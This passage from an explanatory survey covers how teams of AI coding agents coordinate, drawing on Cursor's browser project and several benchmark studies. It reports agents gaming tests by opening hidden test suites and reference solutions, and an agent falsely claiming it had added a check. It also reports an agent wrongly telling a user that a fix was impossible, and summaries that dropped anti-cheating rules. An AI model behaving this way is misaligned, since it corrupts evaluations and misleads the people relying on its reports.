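The next design gave the agents different jobs. A planner wrote the approach, an executor oversaw the work and handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to start another. This solved most of the coordination problems. But every round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had gone in a bad direction couldn't correct course until the next round.

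To avoid these rounds, Lin dropped the judge, gave the planning to the executor and had it run continuously. The executor now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge the results and decide when the project was finished. It would pause at random, write code itself instead of delegating, or declare the work complete too soon.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part in the same way. Each worker takes one task, does it in its own copy of the repository, and reports to the planner that assigned it. Workers don't talk to one another, whereas twenty agents that all coordinated directly would form 190 pairs that might need to exchange messages. Lin told Willison that most commits merged without conflict, even with about 2,000 agents running at the peak,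 because the planners gave out tasks that didn't overlap much.

The team had also included an integrator, an agent that checked everyone's work and merged it. Lin added it to control quality and to stop workers from all trying to merge at once. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, work piled up, so Lin removed the integrator and let the workers resolve their own conflicts. The browser team eventually peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, which would have left the integrator 3.6 seconds for each.

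In January 2026, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. By July, he reported that they were bad at it and tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to give up their own. Cursor's newer harness instead has a neutral agent resolve each conflict. This brings back part of the integrator's job, but only for changes that conflict, so the rest don't have to wait.

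Some of the waiting came from shared tools and hardware, not from how the agents divided their tasks. Git and Cargo, the tool that builds Rust programs, use locks that hardly matter to one programmer. With hundreds of agents on a machine, those locks slowed the work, and so did the disk, because the agents were all compiling the same large program at once. In a later run, the agents split the browser into many self-contained packages, which raised *p*, the parallel share of the work in Amdahl's law. They then spent much less time waiting for the compiler, and the team's throughput rose several times over.

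### Why Cursor let errors through

While Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, a typo or a changed function name could stop the whole team. Even correct changes can break the build when combined. Once the shared code was broken, workers who needed a clean build before they could commit had a reason to fix it, whatever their own task was. Lin saw many agents try to fix the same error and interfere with one another's repairs. The rule had recreated Carlini's kernel problem, in which all the agents faced the same failure.

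A strict rule also slows a team down when nothing is wrong. If checking a change takes a minute and the gate tests changes one at a time, at most 60 can pass in an hour. Carlini's agents ran about 2,000 sessions in two weeks, or around six an hour, so one such gate would have been enough for them. Cursor's team would have needed more than sixteen gates at its peak.

Lin therefore let workers commit code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them. He says that the error rate stayed small and constant, and that errors usually disappeared within a few commits. Even if errors don't accumulate, the code may rarely be free of them. Suppose 2% of 1,000 commits an hour break something, and each fault lasts six minutes. (The 2% and the six minutes are invented for illustration.) On average two faults are then present, and if they arrive independently, anyone who downloads the code at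 a random moment has only about a 14% chance of getting a working version. Lin concluded that a team like this needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it before release.

### The argument over the browser

Cursor had no such branch when it announced the browser on January 14, 2026. Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Recent pull requests had been merged even though automatic checks were failing.

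The 100 commits alone are weaker evidence than they look. At the team's peak pace they would cover about six minutes, and renaming a single function can cause dozens of compiler errors. Frequent, brief faults could therefore look much the same as code that had never compiled. But Cursor had pointed readers to the repository without naming a version that worked, so nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was right.

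Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the repository was "a live incubator for the harness" and that the agents sometimes left it incomplete but did converge on working code. He had since merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. Willison followed the new instructions on January 19 and got a working browser window. It displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. It's unclear how much of the repair was the agents' own work, since commenters found several user names in the commit history. The fixed version shows that the code could be repaired, but not that the agents would have repaired it unaided. Better evidence on that point is Lin's account of the later reorganisation, in which the code was badly broken when the run began and the agents had it working again within a few days.

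Critics also objected to the browser's use of existing libraries. Cursor's chief executive had said the rendering engine was built from scratch and had its own system for running JavaScript. The commenter nindalf called the browser the open-source engine Servo "with extra steps". nindalf found that the project depended on two libraries associated with Servo, html5ever and cssparser, and on rquickjs, which connects Rust programs to an existing JavaScript engine.

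That was too harsh, since the browser used the Servo components only for limited jobs such as splitting HTML into its basic elements. Willison took the obvious display errors as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine. But a borrowed library, Taffy, computed two of the main types of page layout, and wilsonzlin acknowledged that the JavaScript engine had grown out of a copy of his earlier parser project. He agreed that the agents should have written some of the borrowed parts themselves and began removing those parts. He also blamed his instructions, because he hadn't specified which libraries the agents weren't allowed to use.

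One of the borrowed libraries, the JavaScript engine QuickJS, was a side effect of dividing the work. An agent needed to run JavaScript while others were still building the browser's own engine, so it added QuickJS, intending to remove it later. Another agent had disabled JavaScript while the browser's engine was unfinished, and JavaScript was still off when Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison on January 22.

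The most serious technical criticism came from polyglotfacto, a browser developer who examined how the program schedules its work. Under the web standard, redrawing the page is one of the tasks in a browser's queue. The agents had a copy of the standard in their repository but misread it, and their design document treated redrawing as separate from ordinary tasks. Neither the Rust compiler nor a screenshot would normally expose such a mistake. polyglotfacto said the design could never support a real web engine, and thought human experts should set the architecture and leave agents to fill in features.

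Cursor's staff didn't claim that the browser was ready for use. According to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", and one of its engineers said he wouldn't replace Chrome with it. In July Lin wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes how embedding-shapes built a rival browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days. Its 20,000 lines of Rust displayed HTML and CSS without any Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Cursor's agents had written about 1.6 million lines. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two projects had different goals and a person steered the smaller one throughout, but it does show that the size of Cursor's code is a poor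 measure of what its agents had achieved.

### What extra agents buy

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, later ran controlled comparisons between a single agent and a main agent that could delegate to others. On randomly chosen projects, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. For the same money, the single agent did as well or better.

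How soon the extra agents helped depended on what the tests checked. In one benchmark, NL2Repo, agents write a Python library from a description, and the tests call its parts separately. After five minutes, teams passed 47% of the tests and single agents 17%. In the other, ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. The tests run the whole program, so no test can pass until an agent has connected the parts. Teams wrote the connecting file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for single agents, and had no early lead.

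Teams gained more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, but much of that gain came from extra checking rather than parallel work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a team scored 8.8 points above a single agent. Adding one sentence that told the single agent to test the original program thoroughly before starting raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by half. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks more without being told, the team's advantage fell to 2.8 points.

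Lyu and colleagues also let some runs continue for hours and looked at where tests that had once passed began to fail. The usual cause was an edit to code that every input goes through. In one run, the main agent added an error check to its version of a compiler for the programming language Solidity. The check rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import statement contains. The agent then ran 27 tests, but all of them used one-line programs, so it missed the problem. Single agents made edits like this too, but teams' code broke more often and more severely. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

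*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found larger benefits on ProgramBench, at three to seven times the cost of one agent. The gains were biggest on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found the biggest gains on hard ones. The two groups used different harnesses and reasoning settings, which may explain the disagreement. Most of the agent teams in the Samway study also took longer than a single agent, so the extra agents did more total work rather than finishing the same work sooner.

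Results depended heavily on which part of the job the lead agent delegated. On ProgramBench, the lead did best by sending workers to explore the original program and then writing the code itself. This scored as well as delegating every stage and cost half as much. Using more than four workers to write code helped little, because they split the program into more files for the lead to fit together. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the file layout and an empty outline of each function, the lead did best by having workers write the code.

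## Disagreements between agents about interfaces and design

With Commit0's outlines, agents working in parallel know in advance how their pieces will fit together. On most projects they have to settle this themselves. An interface is the place where two pieces of code meet, and both sides have to follow the same conventions about what passes across it and in what form. If two agents follow different conventions, the program will fail even if each piece is correct on its own.

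Destefanis and Aste (2026) give an unusually clear example in *When Agents Coordinate*. They carried out 1,902 runs at University College London, each with up to sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, and graded every run with a fixed set of tests. One task was to calculate invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and teams of four each got it right in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten, and the problem was always when to round.

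The seventh step computes the tax and the eighth formats the invoice. The agent with the seventh step had instructions to pass the tax on unrounded, and the agent with the eighth had instructions to round every figure once, at the end. Suppose an item costs $9.95, with a 15% discount and 10% tax. The discounted price is $8.4575 and the tax is $0.84575, which comes to $9.30 if the program rounds only the total. If it rounds both figures first, it adds $8.46 to $0.85 and gets $9.31. The tests required exact matches, so a one-cent difference was enough to fail them.

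In the smaller teams, one agent had both steps and so both halves of the rule, but no agent in the teams of eight had both. The teams of eight discussed rounding in all ten of their runs and sent more messages than the teams of four that succeeded. The two instructions look compatible, so it isn't obvious why no team of eight combined them.

Dividing the work this finely doesn't always cause trouble. On a different calculation with sixteen steps, teams of sixteen agents with one step each succeeded in all twenty runs where they could choose how to coordinate. The division seems to cause trouble when it separates steps that rely on the same convention, and it is hard to know in advance whether it will.

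Visible tests would have shown the invoice agents that their totals were a cent off. But the agents can't tell from a wrong total which of the two steps should change, and if each changes its code to suit the other, the steps may still not match. In a team using GPT-6.1 Sol, Lyu and colleagues saw a mismatch that was easier to repair. One worker called another worker's module with an argument the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third worker fixed the module.

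### Brooks's law and the cost of talking

Software engineers have long had an explanation for why large teams struggle. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Part of his argument was about communication. A team of *n* people contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so if every pair has to coordinate, the number of channels grows much faster than the team. Four people form 6 pairs, eight form 28 and sixteen form 120.

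Destefanis and Aste measured how far this holds for agents on two kinds of task. In one, each agent had part of the specification for a single function, and the team had to piece it together. In the other, each agent had one or more consecutive steps of a chain, like the invoice calculation. In both, the number of messages per run grew roughly with the square of team size. On the shared specification, it rose from 6.1 with two agents to 71.3 with eight.

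Much of that growth came from agents contacting one another for the first time, usually early in the run. Going from two agents to eight increases the number of possible pairs 28-fold, but the number of messages rose only about twelvefold, so each pair talked less on average. The table shows how many pairs stayed in contact, meaning that at least one agent sent the other more than one message. These figures are calculated from the average number of partners per agent.

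| Agents | Possible pairs | Pairs in contact, shared specification | Pairs in contact, chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 120 | Not tested | 2.2 |

Brooks's formula works fairly well for the shared specification and badly for the chain, where an agent mostly needs to agree with its neighbours. This is consistent with Brooks, who applied the formula to work in which every part must be coordinated with every other. Even the figure of 21.9 is probably somewhat inflated, because the shared specification had only four parts. In teams of eight, four agents had no part and sent 62% of the messages, since they had to ask the others for everything.

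On the sixteen-step chain, the number of messages stopped growing, with 47.0 per run for eight agents and 46.8 for sixteen. The larger teams had switched from messaging individuals to broadcasting to everyone. The message count therefore understates how much large teams communicate, because a broadcast counts as one message however many agents read it. If each recipient is counted separately, the total rises from about 120 messages with eight agents to about 520 with sixteen, a factor of 4.3, which is the same as the growth in the number of pairs of agents. The close match is probably partly luck. Still, if agents read all their messages, each agent in the larger team had about twice as many to read.

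### Shared files and named coordinators

Any number of agents can read the same file, but a message has to be repeated for each agent. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through shared files, the teams wrote about 42% fewer tokens on the shared specification. On the chain, the same rule increased tokens written by about 10%, because the agents were already passing their work in files. With sixteen agents, the rule raised the total from 333,000 tokens per run to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without it.

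Destefanis and Aste also tried naming one agent as coordinator, by adding a sentence to that agent's prompt without telling the others. Messages did not concentrate on the coordinator, and success did not reliably improve. In one version of the shared specification, two agents had contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid, so a coordinator should have helped. Teams of eight succeeded in 69 of 91 runs without a coordinator and 69 of 93 with one. Success is a rough measure here, since a team could settle the dispute and still choose the rule that the tests rejected. The experiment also tested only the title of coordinator, whereas Cursor's planners have the much stronger role of deciding which agent does what.

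Those 184 runs come from a second round of experiments, which Destefanis and Aste added after discovering that agents had been reading the answers. In the main experiments, agents could open files outside their working folders. They opened the hidden test suite in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77, although no prompt had asked them to look or forbidden it. For the second round, which had 244 runs in all, Destefanis and Aste put harmless placeholders where the agents had found the real files. Agents opened the placeholder for the hidden tests in 80% of the runs and the placeholder for another agent's prompt in 66%.

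An agent that opens the hidden tests is looking for the answers, but opening a teammate's prompt may be more innocent, since the missing part of the specification is there. The findings on files and coordinators held up in the second round, so the leak doesn't explain them. Destefanis and Aste did not repeat the invoice calculation under these conditions, but access to the answers would hardly explain ten failures out of ten.

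### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination on real code. Each of its 652 tasks, drawn from twelve open-source libraries, consists of two small features that affect overlapping or related code. Two agents take one feature each. They can message each other at any time, but they work on separate copies of the code and can't see each other's changes. The benchmark then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. Khatua and colleagues had checked that all the features for a given version of a library could work together.

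The first results appeared in January 2026 and cover models from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 48% of the tasks when one agent wrote both features and 28% when two agents wrote one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 26%. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success dropped from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Part of that drop may be because larger teams had more features to get right. If each extra agent added a feature that also had to pass, and features passed independently, a team of four would succeed about 47% of the time, which is still well above the actual result.

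Two results in the later conference version of the paper make it less likely that the tasks themselves explain the agents' failures. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair.

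Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and attributed the failure in 42% of them to wrong expectations: one agent had explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one run, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where its code would go. The first agent then wrote its change as though the partner's code would never arrive.

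Broken commitments accounted for 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later said it had, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner had relied on the promise and had no way to verify it. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as vague messages or unanswered questions. In one case, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred but got no reply, and both agents went ahead on their own assumptions. The order of the three causes is uncertain because there were only 50 runs. The conference version also reports that agents had trouble using version control to coordinate.

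An agent can also acknowledge a warning and ignore it. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner not to add a section and a "guid" type (a format for identifiers) to the partner's branch, because that would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the guid type. Its version left out the curly braces that the format required, and the tests failed because the merge kept that version. Cursor's SQLite agents also duplicated one another's designs. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu said he had expected agents who could "speak English" to coordinate more closely, but their fluency often hid the failures.

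### Why fewer conflicts did not help

Messages reduced merge conflicts. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5's agents succeeded on 13.9% of tasks when they couldn't message each other and 20.4% when they could. But the final success rate was 27.9% either way.

This is partly because of how the benchmark merges code. If the ordinary merge doesn't produce a working program, the benchmark tries keeping both agents' lines, then has a small model resolve what is left. These steps resolved many of the conflicts that better communication would have prevented, so the agents gained little by avoiding them. Communication would have helped more on a project where a conflict blocks the merge.

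The agents also talked mainly about where to make their changes. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 51.5% when it didn't. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed what values their parameters should have. In another, one agent kept a Python class as a "dataclass", for which Python writes the set-up code automatically, while the other turned it into an ordinary class with its own set-up code. The second agent correctly predicted that the changes would merge cleanly, but the two designs were incompatible.

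*Claim Plane* (2026) makes it possible to separate the two problems. It used 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, half of them labelled as conflicting, and ran each pair three times. On conflicting pairs, 3 of 45 runs passed when the agents worked at the same time, and 27 of 45 passed when one agent finished before the other began. Merge conflicts were only part of the difference, since the parallel agents' changes merged successfully in 15 runs but 12 of those then failed the tests. On pairs without a conflict, 18 of 45 runs passed whether the agents worked at the same time or in turn, so coordination probably had little to do with the failures there.

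*Claim Plane* also tested a system that lets two agents work in parallel only if their planned edits are unlikely to conflict. The system's more reliable version was as successful as always having agents take turns, mostly because it made them take turns in 87 of 90 runs.

### Results with newer models

Two agents still did much worse than one in a test with Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. *Relic* (2026) tested 47 pairs of features from CooperBench. A single agent completed both features in 26 cases, while two agents with one feature each succeeded in 13, again half as many. With Relic, a system for organising teams of agents, two agents using the same model succeeded in 28 cases. Better organisation closed the gap, though the two-case lead over a single agent could easily be chance. On the full benchmark, after removing broken tasks, Relic's success rate was 79.1%. The best published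 result for two equal agents was 59.1%, and a lead agent with one other member had reached 74.4%. CooperBench's original figure of about 25% is therefore well out of date, even if some of the underlying difficulty remains.

Agents also have trouble when the interface lies between separate repositories. *WideSWE* (2026) tested seven setups on a benchmark of 120 tasks, each requiring matching changes in several repositories to complete one feature or fix. The best setup succeeded on 42.5% of them. Working on each repository independently recovered some changes that agents had otherwise missed, but it didn't raise the overall success rate. When agents worked on the repositories together, they could use information from one to write and check changes in another.

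### Ten ways to organise a team

A team's structure determines which agent is responsible for an interface. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten structures on ten web applications from university software courses. Its benchmark, MSEval, usually has four agents build an application from a list of requirements. An automated grader then tests the running application, scores it out of 100 and reports what failed, and the agents have up to three rounds to improve it. Three models attempted every combination of project and structure.

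The differences could be large. On an instant-messaging app, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 89.9 when the agents worked in a pipeline, one stage after another, and 43.0 when they proposed changes for a reviewer to approve, as in an open-source project. But Ren and colleagues ran just three trials of the messaging app and generally reran the other projects only when a result looked abnormal.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, show how misleading a single experiment can be. They compared three setups on 100 customer-service tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. The setups differed in how agents learned about earlier failures. There were none on the first attempt, so all three should have done about equally well. But one beat another by 18 percentage points on that attempt, a statistically significant difference. When they repeated the experiment, the same setup came out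 3 points behind.

They found that seven of ten published gains from better coordination were smaller than 12 points, the upper end of the range they estimated for the difference between two equivalent setups. Those gains may still be real, since they come from other models and tasks, and a small trial on airline tasks showed almost no such variation. But reliably detecting a 10-point gain would take about 390 tasks per setup, or 250 if both setups attempt the same ones. CooperBench's gap of about 20 points on 652 tasks is too large to dismiss as noise. The number of messages can vary even more than the success rate. In two sets of runs with the same configuration of the shared specification, Destefanis and Aste recorded averages of 31.4 and 2.0 messages per run.

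Comparing only the best and worst of ten structures exaggerates the noise further. If all ten were equally good and single-run scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs would average about 31 points. MSEval's averages are more trustworthy because each covers ten projects and three models. They range from 73.5 for open-source review to 83.3 for two structures, one where agents write the acceptance tests first and one where they rotate roles. With the same assumed standard deviation, chance alone would produce a range of about 6 points. Open-source review is therefore probably worse, but the six structures that averaged between 81.5 and 83.3 are too close to rank.

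Results for individual projects suggest why structure might matter. On a system for managing a company's assets, agents averaged 82.4 when each was responsible for a complete feature and 57.2 when they specialised in either the visible pages or the server behind them. Lending out an asset requires changing the stored data, respecting the boundaries between companies and adding a log entry. If agents are responsible only for layers, no agent is responsible for making the whole operation work. On a system for managing permissions, which divides neatly into a settings page and a service that answers queries, the layer specialists had the highest average, 96.3. Each average covers only three models, but the pattern fits the invoice failure, where the best place to divide the work also depended on which decisions belonged together.

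Feedback from the grader usually helped. Scores rose in 82% of the 600 steps from one round to the next, and 94.7% of runs ended above their first score. But some rounds lowered the score because time ran out with the code half finished or a repair broke something else. In one run on the messaging app, where a manager planned and reviewed the other agents' work, the third round fixed profile editing and the documentation but broke user search, friend requests and sending messages. The score fell from 80.9 to 66.0.

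Ren and colleagues also sorted 1,440 failed checks by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed checks | Share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete logic or unusual cases | 32.2% | 88% |
| Missing feature | 23.8% | 75% |
| Login, sessions and permissions | 11.9% | 46% |
| An earlier step failed, so later ones could not work | 11.0% | 39% |
| Security and encrypted connections | 8.5% | 78% |
| Other faults | 6.1% | 38% |
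| Gaps in documentation | 3.9% | 26% |
| Connecting the parts and the user interface | 2.6% | 22% |

More than half of the failures were missing or incomplete features, and only 2.6% were directly about connecting the parts, which suggests that unfinished work was a bigger problem than mismatched parts. Ren and colleagues consider failures that spread from an earlier step specific to teams, because one agent's mistake can make another agent's correct work fail. In one run, a single fault led the grader to skip 14 later checks. But an agent working alone would also lose those checks if it broke the login page, and MSEval has no single-agent runs for comparison.

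The categories describe what was wrong with the finished application, so they may hide some failures of coordination. A feature could be missing because it was too difficult, because time ran out, or because each agent left it to another.

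## Lost context: what agents forget between sessions

Even when agents agree on an interface or a design, someone has to remember the agreement for the whole project. But an agent can fill its context window many times over days of work.

### How a decision disappears

When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses have the model write a summary that replaces the original record. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Each later summary starts from the previous one, so it can lose more information but can't recover any unless the agent looks it up again in the project's files.

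*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) traces one such loss. A user of the coding tool Pi kept getting stray line breaks and spaces when copying text from it, and asked an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent found that it could intercept Pi's copying function and clean up the text there, and it decided to do so. But it had recorded this decision only in its reasoning, the working text a model produces before it acts, and hadn't yet written any code when its context window filled up. The compacted record left out the reasoning, and the agent then built a workaround and told the user that intercepting the copy was impossible.

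Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that moment. With a window large enough to avoid compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With Pi's standard summary, it did so in 13 of 35. A third method kept the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, along with a short record of each command. With that method, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. Woolford and Suzuki designed the third method, and they tested only this one case, which they picked because compaction had gone wrong in it. But they registered their predictions in advance, and the difference was larger with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept to the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a version of their method and in none of 20 with the standard summary. All 20 of those standard summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way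 to intercept the copy.

When Carlini's agents started a new session, they didn't even have a summary, only the code, the tests and their predecessors' notes.

### What files and tests can restore

A new agent can run a complete test suite to find out exactly what works now, but it can't learn from the results why an earlier agent chose one design over another, or that three agents have already tried the obvious repair for a failing test and given up. Agents usually delete failed attempts, so the code often contains no record of them, and the next agent may repeat them.

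In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much extra work lost context causes. They interrupted agents that were fixing bugs from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source projects, and gave the unfinished code to a second agent. Some of the second agents received only the files, while others also received the first agent's full log or notes based on it. Over 2,172 runs from 181 stopping points, the log or notes reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 20 to 59%. The share of bugs solved rose by only 1 to 15 percentage points, and for two of the three models the gains from notes could have been due to chance. Agents given only the files therefore mostly reached the same result, but with much more work. They needed the most work when the first agent had already seen a test fail and edited the code in response. All three models were fairly small. The tests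 that decided success were also hidden, so a team with complete visible tests would probably have less to rediscover.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated what the files preserve from what a summary adds. They chose tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped one of those runs partway. A model then cut the history to a tenth of its length, and the agent continued with only as many steps as the original run had left. The table gives success rates for the coding tasks, which also came from SWE-bench. The bottom row gives the average success rate with summaries by twelve models.

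| What the agent started from | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Partly finished code, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Partly finished code and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

Late in a task, the files alone preserved most of the progress, and the summary added another 14 points. Each column covers only about 32 tasks, so the small reversal at 25% means little. In web research, where the findings existed only in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% for early stops to 34.6% for late ones. Among failed runs, agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work if the summary had left out something critical.

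This was a harsh test because the coding histories were short, which limited the summaries to a few hundred tokens, and the step limit left agents no time to look up what they had lost. On a real project, they could usually recover more, with overhead similar to what KC and Budathoki measured.

### How much of the program fits in one session

The C compiler project used 2 billion input tokens in about 2,000 sessions, an average of about a million per session. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, or about a million tokens at roughly ten tokens per line. In an average session, an agent could therefore have read the finished program once, with no input tokens left for anything else.

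In practice it must have seen much less, because the harness resends the prompt after every tool call, and token counts normally include the repeats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a session makes 50 calls with an average prompt of 20,000 tokens. It uses a million input tokens but holds only about 2% of the finished program at a time. The program was much smaller in early sessions, so the problem grew as the project went on.

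Most changes don't require knowledge of the whole program, though. *Stratum* (Sehgal, 2026) examined 752 bug fixes and found that the median fix edited two files. Those files and the ones they directly import made up less than a tenth of the repository, so the difficulty is mostly in finding the relevant files. In a small experiment on eight real bugs, an agent starting a new session found the file responsible in 21 of 24 attempts when it had notes from an earlier session, and in 6 of 24 when it could only search the code. The notes came from investigations of the same bugs, so they were unusually relevant. Compilers are also a hard case for this approach, because an agent may need only two files to write a fix, but the fix can break features almost anywhere.

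### Notes, scratchpads and fresh starts

Carlini told his agents to keep extensive README and progress files and update them often. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks, which the tests can't supply. He also kept test output short to save space in the context window. The test script printed a few lines at most and put the details in a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so a simple text search would find both.

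Notes help only if agents write them and later read them. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) argues that agents don't do this reliably when they can choose whether to. It cites a heavy user of a coding agent who counted 59 compactions in 26 days, built an elaborate set of memory files, and then had to keep making the agent use them.

Notes also pile up. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes an eight-month, 633,446-line project in which the agent largely ran its own memory system, under a human operator. The system had recorded 186 dead ends, and the operator judged only 47 worth keeping. Without that sorting, later agents would have had to search about four times as many warnings. Some warnings could also be out of date, since an approach that failed before may work once someone has fixed another part of the program.

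For the browser, Lin had agents frequently rewrite their scratchpad file instead of adding to it, to prevent them from gradually drifting away from their original goal. Rewriting keeps the file short and current, but like summarising, it can drop a reason or a failed attempt. Agents also summarised their sessions automatically at the context limit, and their instructions included reminders to stay on course and encouragement to question earlier assumptions. In the final design, workers' reports to their planners also covered findings, concerns and any departures from the plan.

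On the SQLite project, Lin had agents record design decisions in shared documents. Code that relied on a decision referenced the document, and the compiler checked that the reference was valid. An agent editing that code would come across the reason for it without searching. The agents also wrote a short guide for their successors. Lin doesn't report how much each measure helped on its own.

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of shared files. Their system, AiScientist, has a team of agents carry out machine-learning research. Agents can only add to experiment logs, but they can replace short-lived information, such as the state of a current task. For plans and analyses, the system keeps the old versions as well as the current one. Each agent starts with an index of the files and opens only the ones it needs.

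Removing this arrangement lowered the average score from 33.7 to 27.3 on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, the share of entries that won a medal fell from 82% to 50%. Agents without the files still submitted mostly valid entries, but they did worse in the later rounds of improvement, which depend on the results of earlier experiments. These experiments can take hours and often don't reveal why a result is poor, so good notes may help more there than in a project with fast, complete tests.

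Saving the full conversation doesn't seem to work as well. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, wrote it to disk before each summary and told the agent where to find it. No model did better with this log than with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a three-paper sample of PaperBench. An unsorted log may be too long to be useful.

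A harness can also clear the context window and start a new agent with a written handoff. Anthropic used such resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work early as it neared its context limit, and summaries didn't fix this. Anything missing from the handoff is lost, but a fresh start protects standing instructions, which repeated summaries can lose. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of ProgramBench runs had dropped about one of the task's three rules against cheating by the first compaction and about two by the tenth, even though the model was told to preserve constraints. Carlini's harness gave every new session the same instruction file, so repeated summaries couldn't drop those instructions between sessions.

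### Mistakes that carry over

Summaries and notes can also preserve mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs, mostly on command-line or software tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first wrong step (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*). After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

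Errors also came in clusters. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task would produce clusters anyway. The clusters are also fairly short. If each wrong step has a 40.4% chance of leading to another, the average streak lasts

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.404} \approx 1.7 \text{ steps}.$$

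An agent can therefore quickly return to work that looks sensible while the original mistake remains in place. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own. These runs averaged only about 30 steps. On a longer project, the next agent would inherit the faulty work, possibly with a note that it was finished.

Tests help protect against inherited mistakes. Agents on software tasks overlooked their own mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. On command-line tasks, which gave less feedback, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues treat this comparison as tentative because the samples were smaller. But tests check code, so they can miss mistaken beliefs that an agent inherits. In the Pi session, for example,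 no failing test would have shown the agent that its first plan was still possible.

### Cursor's case for separate planners

Lin thinks context also explains why Cursor separates planning from execution. An agent working alone on a large project has to keep the overall goal, its current position and the details of the code in one context window. Splitting the roles keeps those details out of the planner's window and lets each worker use its whole window for one task. Lin suspects that this freed space, more than parallel work, lets Cursor's teams grow.

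The SQLite runs can't settle the question, because the newer harness also changed the version control system, the handling of conflicts, the reviews and the shared documents. A better test would keep the planner but allow only one worker at a time, and compare the pair with a single agent that has the same token budget. If Lin is right, most of the benefit should remain, but it should largely disappear if the planner also has to read every worker's full transcript. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends experiments like this, which change one property while keeping the task and budget fixed. One experiment it proposes varies how many steps pass between learning a fact and using it, under different methods of summarising.

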